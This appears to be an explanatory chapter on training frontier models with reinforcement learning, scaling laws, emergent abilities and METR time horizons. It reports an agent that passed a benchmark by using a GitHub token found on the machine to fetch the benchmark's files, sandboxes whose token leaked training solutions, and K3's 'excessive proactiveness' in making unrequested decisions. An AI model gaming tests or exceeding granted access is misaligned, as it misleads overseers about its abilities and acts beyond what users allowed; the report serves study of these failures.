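A is called the advantage. Suppose the delivery robot's model makes four attempts at a delivery in a simulator and only the first reaches the side door. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each.

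The update then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over every token the model wrote in every attempt:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. At the start of the update ρ is 1, and the formula changes the scores as pretraining does, except that each change is multiplied by A. If the token "left" had a probability of 0.2 and the step size is 1, its score goes up by 0.8 × 1.73 = 1.38 where it appeared in the successful attempt and down by 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.46 where it appeared in a failed one. The clip function limits how far one update can go. With ε at 0.2, the model gets full credit for raising the probability of "left" from 0.20 to 0.24 in the successful attempt, but no additional credit for raising it further.

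Training makes the same basic adjustment whether a model is learning to predict web text, copy demonstrations or act. The three cases differ in who wrote the tokens and whether training raises or lowers their probabilities.

If every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. K2-Horizon's software discards such groups. The method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If the robot drove over a flower bed on the one successful run, training makes it more likely to do that again.

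Developers have changed many details since. K2-Horizon uses between 8 and 128 attempts per task, caps ρ at 2 instead of clipping it on both sides, and ignores tokens from the environment, such as search results, because the model did not write them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that some such choices affect how good a model can eventually get, and that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations first, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

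### Practice in millions of sandboxes

To train an agent this way, developers need places where it can act and fail safely. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment, usually a virtual one, that software can create, copy and delete. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walkthrough of Moonshot's technical report, states that K3's training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes, built from about 1.5 million different starting images.

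Moonshot first ran the sandboxes in containers, a light form of isolation in which they share the core of one operating system. Aggressive agents crashed the operating system, so the company switched to small virtual machines. A sandbox can spend about 98 per cent of its lifetime waiting for the model to compute, so the system pauses it during the wait and resumes it in about 49 milliseconds. When an attempt ends, the software can copy the sandbox and grade the attempt in the copy, leaving the original undisturbed.

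Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine separate versions of K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Each problem came with a token budget, and a model that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot then distilled the nine models into one, using them as teachers. The final model made its own attempts, and for each token it received a reward based on how the probability it assigned to that token compared with the probability the relevant teacher assigned.

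It has become common to train several specialist models and then combine them. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, in science and mathematics, in agentic coding, and in helpfulness and safety. The Chinese company Kuaishou trained five for different kinds of coding work, running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). K2-Horizon was also built from five specialists, but by combining their weights directly, which took a few minutes. The merged model beat the relevant specialist on several tests but scored 19.5 per cent on a test of banking tasks, against the specialist's 24.0, so the specialists' results are not a reliable guide to how the combined model will perform.

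According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), Moonshot instead trained K3.1 Pro with joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", using much more post-training compute than K3 had and a shared system to check the quality of the practice environments. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent.

K2-Horizon gives the clearest public list of what such rewards measure.

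| Domain | What the model does | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches the web and Wikipedia, then submits an answer | A language model compares the answer with the known one |
| Tool use | Changes records in a database, sometimes for a simulated customer | Software checks the final records, and a language model grades other points |
| Knowledge work | Produces documents and other files | A language model grades the files against a list of criteria |
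| Reasoning | Solves problems in mathematics, science and coding | Fixed rules, or a language model where rules are not enough |
| Instruction following | Obeys constraints on its answer, or admits that it does not know | Software checks some constraints, and a language model judges the rest |

All five domains use a language model for at least part of the grading, so "verifiable" covers everything from a strict software test to another model's judgment. Training can also reinforce mistakes that the grader misses.

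Part of the apparent improvement can also come from making fewer faulty tool calls. The knowledge-work specialist's optimised reward, which included penalties for malformed, invented or repeated calls, rose from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent. With the penalties excluded, it rose from 69.3 to 80.3 per cent, so about half of the gain came from avoiding such calls rather than from doing the tasks better.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

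Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or just makes it more reliable at things it could already do. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the original model could already find the solutions, but less often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their trained models solved more problems than the original models when each problem got one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when each problem got dozens or hundreds of attempts. One reason to expect this is that the update rule has nothing to reinforce unless at least one attempt in a group succeeds.

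In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, then replaced the learned weight changes with far smaller ones that were nearly 15,000 times more compressible on average. The compressed versions kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance. Such a small update can hold little new knowledge, which suggests that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed before this training.

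However, a small update could still combine old skills in a new way. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented a set of text-editing functions that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two together. The model then solved longer chains, which it had not been trained on. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues, using probabilities, that training on solvable sub-tasks builds complex solutions absent from the original model.

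Both sides can find support because the evidence can depend on how many times the model was tested before training. Suppose a task needs ten consecutive steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the task 35 per cent of the time. Someone who ran 32 attempts before training would probably have seen no successes and would call the result a new ability, while someone who ran 10,000 would have seen about ten and would say the model already had the ability.

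K2-Horizon's knowledge-work specialist shows some of both effects. During training, its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 73.3 to 89.3 per cent, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 90.7 to 98.1 per cent. The team attributes most of the gain to making existing solutions more reliable. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show whether the solutions to the additional tasks were new, because a model that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has an 85 per cent chance of failing all 32.

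The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens and combines skills from earlier training, and that the combinations can be effectively new. An agent normally gets one attempt at a delivery, so a rise in its success rate from one in 1,000 to one in three matters whatever the cause. Because such increases are possible, failing to find a dangerous ability in a pretrained model is weak evidence that it will be absent after post-training.

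### What stands in for a specification

None of these stages gives the model a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. Developers have demonstrations, rewards and written principles instead, and each of them conveys what the developers want only approximately. (The problem this creates for assurance comes up again with the older methods.)

A single number in a reward can determine how a model behaves. For answerable questions, K2-Horizon's training gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting ignorance. A model that can tell a question is answerable therefore scores better on average by guessing whenever it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. That threshold may be reasonable for trivia, but few people would accept it for a robot deciding whether it is safe to cross a road.

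The choice of practice tasks also has side effects. Moonshot AI warns of "excessive proactiveness" in K3, which may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous or a small problem comes up. The company links this to its emphasis on long, difficult tasks during training and advises users to state explicit limits in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to one training reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for "playful use of language", accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to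 answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

The developers had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs went into later fine-tuning data, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot, but if a reward slightly favoured, say, skipping a final safety check, that habit could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

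A model can also pass a test in an unintended way. The K2-Horizon researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the 500 passing attempts by their largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It flagged 24 of them as exploiting something in the test instead of solving the task. In one, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database, but the log it needed disappeared when it opened the database. The agent found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the benchmark's public files and downloaded a fresh copy of the log. It then recovered all 11 records, and the attempt passed because they were correct.

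The same kind of loophole existed during training. The team had put a GitHub token in its sandboxes so that agents could make more requests, but at first the token also gave them access, by mistake, to private files containing solutions to the training tasks. When an agent copies a solution and passes, the training update makes the model more likely to repeat every step of that attempt, including the search for the answers.

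## What does scaling predict, and what does it miss?

A frontier training run usually costs too much to repeat, so developers train small models first and use the results to forecast how a large one will perform. They make the forecast with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error or success rate to its size, data or computing power. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model does while answering.

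### Pretraining

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the pretraining loss fell as a power law in the number of weights. Each doubling multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had plenty of data. For a given number of weights, the loss depended little on whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

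The formula most researchers use now comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The team fitted the five constants to the results of more than 400 models and got E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

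Two DeepMind models with nearly the same training compute show how the terms trade off. Gopher has 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion. For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3392 = 0.085 and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849 = 0.142. The table also gives the results with a corrected set of constants from 2024. (Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

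| Model and constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 2022 constants | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Gopher, 2024 constants | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 constants | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Most of its avoidable loss is in the data term, and Chinchilla reduces that term by more than its smaller size increases the size term.

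Developers had built models like Gopher partly on the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because each token needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which means using about ten times as many weights and ten times as much text.

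Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, which could have made short runs look worse than they were. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that the gradual reduction was not essential. They reproduced the 2020 result and traced the gap to three other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their compute count, which matters most for small models, and many of theirs had under 100 million weights. They had also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned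 the training settings to each model's size. With all three corrected, the results closely matched those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

The 2022 team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, which scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and took about four times as much compute to run.

The 2022 constants contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The old constants implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight. The new ones are consistent with 20, the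 ratio indicated by the other two methods Hoffmann's team used and by Chinchilla itself. For Gopher's compute, the new constants give a best size of about 72 billion weights, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, compared with 40 billion from the old ones.

The original paper's range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that establishing it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the chart and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a range more than forty times wider than the published one.

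### How far the pretraining forecasts reach

Even a properly fitted scaling law can leave the forecast very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training results and searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

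Forecasts of the loss can still be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the law to small particle-physics models and predicted the losses of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, all to within 1 per cent. The two findings are compatible because the loss curve is nearly flat at large scale. With the 2024 constants, reducing the loss by 1 per cent from Chinchilla's level takes roughly twice the compute, so a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the compute budget.

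Developers have also moved away from the conditions of the 2022 study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per weight is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users would rather have a smaller model that is cheap to run, so it trains the model for much longer. Meta's Llama 2 7B had about 290 tokens per weight, and Google's Gemma 2 9B had about 890. For a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3, it isn't obvious whether N should count all the weights or only those that process each token.

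Hoffmann and colleagues also trained their models on less than one full pass through the data set, whereas developers short of good text now repeat it. In the formula, a repeated token counts the same as a new one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) modified the law to allow for repetition, fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million weights, and tested it on models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 per cent, which is respectable across such different conditions but larger than the difference of about 2 per cent between the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable.

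### Reinforcement learning

A pass rate cannot go above 100 per cent, so it needs a curve that levels off. Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model gets right after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is now the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows, B sets how steeply R rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 2. At C_mid it reaches 40 per cent. Doubling the compute brings it to 52 per cent, doubling again brings it to 58, and a third doubling adds less than two points.

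The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times. The researchers first compared design choices in short runs, then combined the best ones into a single recipe. Next, they removed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of each run and checked it against the second half.

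A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from three repeat runs, was about 0.02.

The curves are most useful for choosing between training methods, because a method that leads early can have a lower ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's final token scores with more numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But these forecasts extend only to two to three times the compute already used, and they cover only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Each one predicts how a run already under way will continue, which is easier than predicting how a different, larger model will perform, as a pretraining law does.

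Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested longer forecasts on agents built from networks much smaller than language models. The agents learned two video games from scratch, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival and exploration game Craftax. The researchers fitted laws to runs of up to 10^17 operations, checked them at ten times that compute, and then used them to plan one training setup per game at 100 times the original limit.

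They found that the measure of success made a big difference. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because it rises unevenly as an agent learns, and in Craftax the law didn't fit the existing data well. The team therefore had every pair of agents play the same set of levels, counted the higher score as a win, and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. At ten times the compute, the predicted ratings were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. At 100 times, both forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high, which means an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one about 61 per cent of the time.

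Craftax was also an exception to the usual rule that more compute favours a larger model. The larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Over this range, the agents learned to enter a dungeon and largely stopped fighting enemies, which had been their main source of points. The researchers suspect that swapping one skill for another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller model gained more from the extra practice it got from the same compute. They doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

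For language models, part of the question is how to allocate compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides it among problems per update, attempts per problem and the number of updates. As the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easier problems, 512 attempts remained best even when the team tried 2,048. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes to learn from on hard ones.

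### Computation at answer time

A finished model can also do better if it gets more computation per question. The simplest way is repeated sampling, in which the model makes k separate attempts. If each has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 0.1, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once. This calculation works for one problem but not for an average over many. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 20 per cent of the time and the other half never. Its average p is still 0.1, but with ten attempts at each problem it would be expected to solve only 45 per cent of them, because extra attempts don't help with the problems it can't solve.

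Another way is longer reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can work through a calculation too long for a single pass through the network. A system can also use both methods together. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems on a mathematics competition with one attempt each, 83 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring system chose among 1,000 answers. Khatri and colleagues found that letting a model reason at greater length during training slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach.

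Repeated sampling changes which model is best to train. Each token costs about 2N operations to generate, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for this to the pretraining formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

They fitted it to 106 small models, including 21 trained for unusually long. They then compared models with equal training budgets and equal answering budgets on predicting the last word of a passage. The best conventional model had 455 million weights, was trained on about 21 tokens per weight, and could make two attempts. It succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time. A model with 37 million weights, trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time. Small, long-trained models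 did better on all eight tasks, and they still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the team tried it.

All of these models had fewer than a billion weights, so the exact ratios may not hold for frontier models. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, which is useful only if something can identify the right one. A coding agent can do this by running its tests on 27 versions of a program. A delivery robot can compare 27 plans for crossing a road, but it has to choose one before seeing how any of them turn out.

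### Why a smooth loss can hide sudden abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show which abilities a model has. Chinchilla beat Gopher by an average of 7.6 points on MMLU but did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula doesn't predict which four. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a scaling law may describe behaviour "without giving a complete causal mechanism".

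Wei, Tay and colleagues described a more worrying version of this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If dangerous abilities appear this way, we could not predict them from tests on small models.

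In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives an answer with one wrong digit the same zero as nonsense. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Small test sets added to the problem because they can't distinguish a success rate of 0.5 per cent from zero.

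Suppose a delivery takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step.

| Compute | Success per step | Success on the whole delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10× | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100× | 95% | 7.7% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10,000× | 98.75% | 53% |
| 100,000× | 99.4% | 73% |

The success rate per step improves steadily, but someone who counts only completed deliveries sees almost nothing for the first two rows and then a rapid rise. Someone who measured single steps could have forecast the whole column. (Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, and their errors often have a common cause, so the real curve would have a different shape.)

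Wei replied in a 2023 essay, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often do need the exact answer, such as 38 for 15 + 23. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell below a certain threshold, even when the researchers used gradual scores.

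Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains that the score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.45, its loss on the right answer improves, but it now picks the wrong one.

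Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo seem to be right about most of the original examples, but that is only partly reassuring. A jump in whole-task success matters to the people around a robot even if the underlying skill improved gradually. Gradual improvement only helps a forecaster who has identified the right skill beforehand and measured it finely enough, which nobody can do for an ability they haven't thought of. The Craftax agents' switch from fighting to exploring was also a real change in behaviour that no choice of scoring would remove.

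### The trend through November 2026

Epoch AI tracks general progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, then chooses the values that best fit the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Because the benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, and it can keep measuring progress after models reach the top of the older ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

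In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 and ahead of the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months. About a week later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

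General capability was therefore still rising quickly in late 2026, with no sign of a slowdown on this measure. But the index plots scores against time, so it combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and can't confirm any one scaling law. It also reduces each model to a single number. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have about the same score, but a company choosing between them for a robot would still have to test both on the robot's tasks.

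## How broad and how long are the tasks one model can do?

Breadth is how many kinds of task a model can do, and length is how much work it can finish on one task without help. A chess program is very narrow but can play a six-hour game unaided, while an early chatbot could discuss almost anything but couldn't complete an afternoon's work. A delivery robot needs both breadth and length because it has to read signs, plan routes and deal with customers for a whole shift.

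### One model, many kinds of work

For most of AI's history, a new task meant training a new model. Vaswani and colleagues trained one transformer to translate English into German, another to translate it into French, and a third to analyse the grammar of English sentences.

Developers now sell one model for a large share of the work people do on computers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for many kinds of demanding projects, including professional documents, coding and operating a computer. Customers can use the same model in an office product, a coding product or their own software, each with a different scaffold.

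A strategy video game is a good test of operating a computer because the model has to click the right things on the screen for long stretches. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, won 98 per cent. At the hardest setting it won 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. The models knew a lot about the game beforehand because it is nearly ten years old, but GPT-6 Astra also won 35 per cent of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. That setting is somewhat easier than the original's. The same model shared first place on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability.

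*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared the late-2026 models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, one of the uses OpenAI advertises. The benchmark covers only fields where its designers expect frontier models to be most valuable. It omits others, such as government and real estate, so it isn't a fair sample of all work.

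Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't cover physical tasks, such as those robots perform. Mollick found that the remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors, which made them harder to describe. This also makes it harder to decide what to test.

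Progress has also been uneven across fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where rewards for reinforcement learning are easy to verify. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

### How METR measures length

METR, a research nonprofit, developed the time horizon, the most widely used measure of task length. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement procedure.

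METR starts with self-contained tasks that software can grade, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

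METR then puts the model in a scaffold with tools, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each of the real ones. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the grading instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes on the task, in minutes. α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

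OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply that β is about 0.56 and α about 4.0, which determine the rest of the curve.

| Required chance of success | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

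The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, the table shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of a 50 per cent success rate, which is far too low for a robot crossing roads.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work by itself, as people often assume. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long list of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of a given length can still have very different success rates on individual tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three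 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest.

The formula is a convenient description but doesn't explain why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a person needs, as it would if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The models ranked in much the same order under both curves. On METR's own tasks, however, a constant risk would give GPT-5 an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's figure of 25.

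### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR published its first results in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offered the explanation that agents often had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together.

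Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and models were approaching that length. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new horizons were generally within the old margins of error. The horizons' doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days.

Recent progress was faster than that. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, put it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

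| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too low. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the set and few long tasks remained to test it. Even 5.3 hours would be six times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than a year earlier,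 whereas doubling every seven months would have produced a threefold rise over that period.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the old task set could measure. Its interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites coverage by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown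 had not yet come.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

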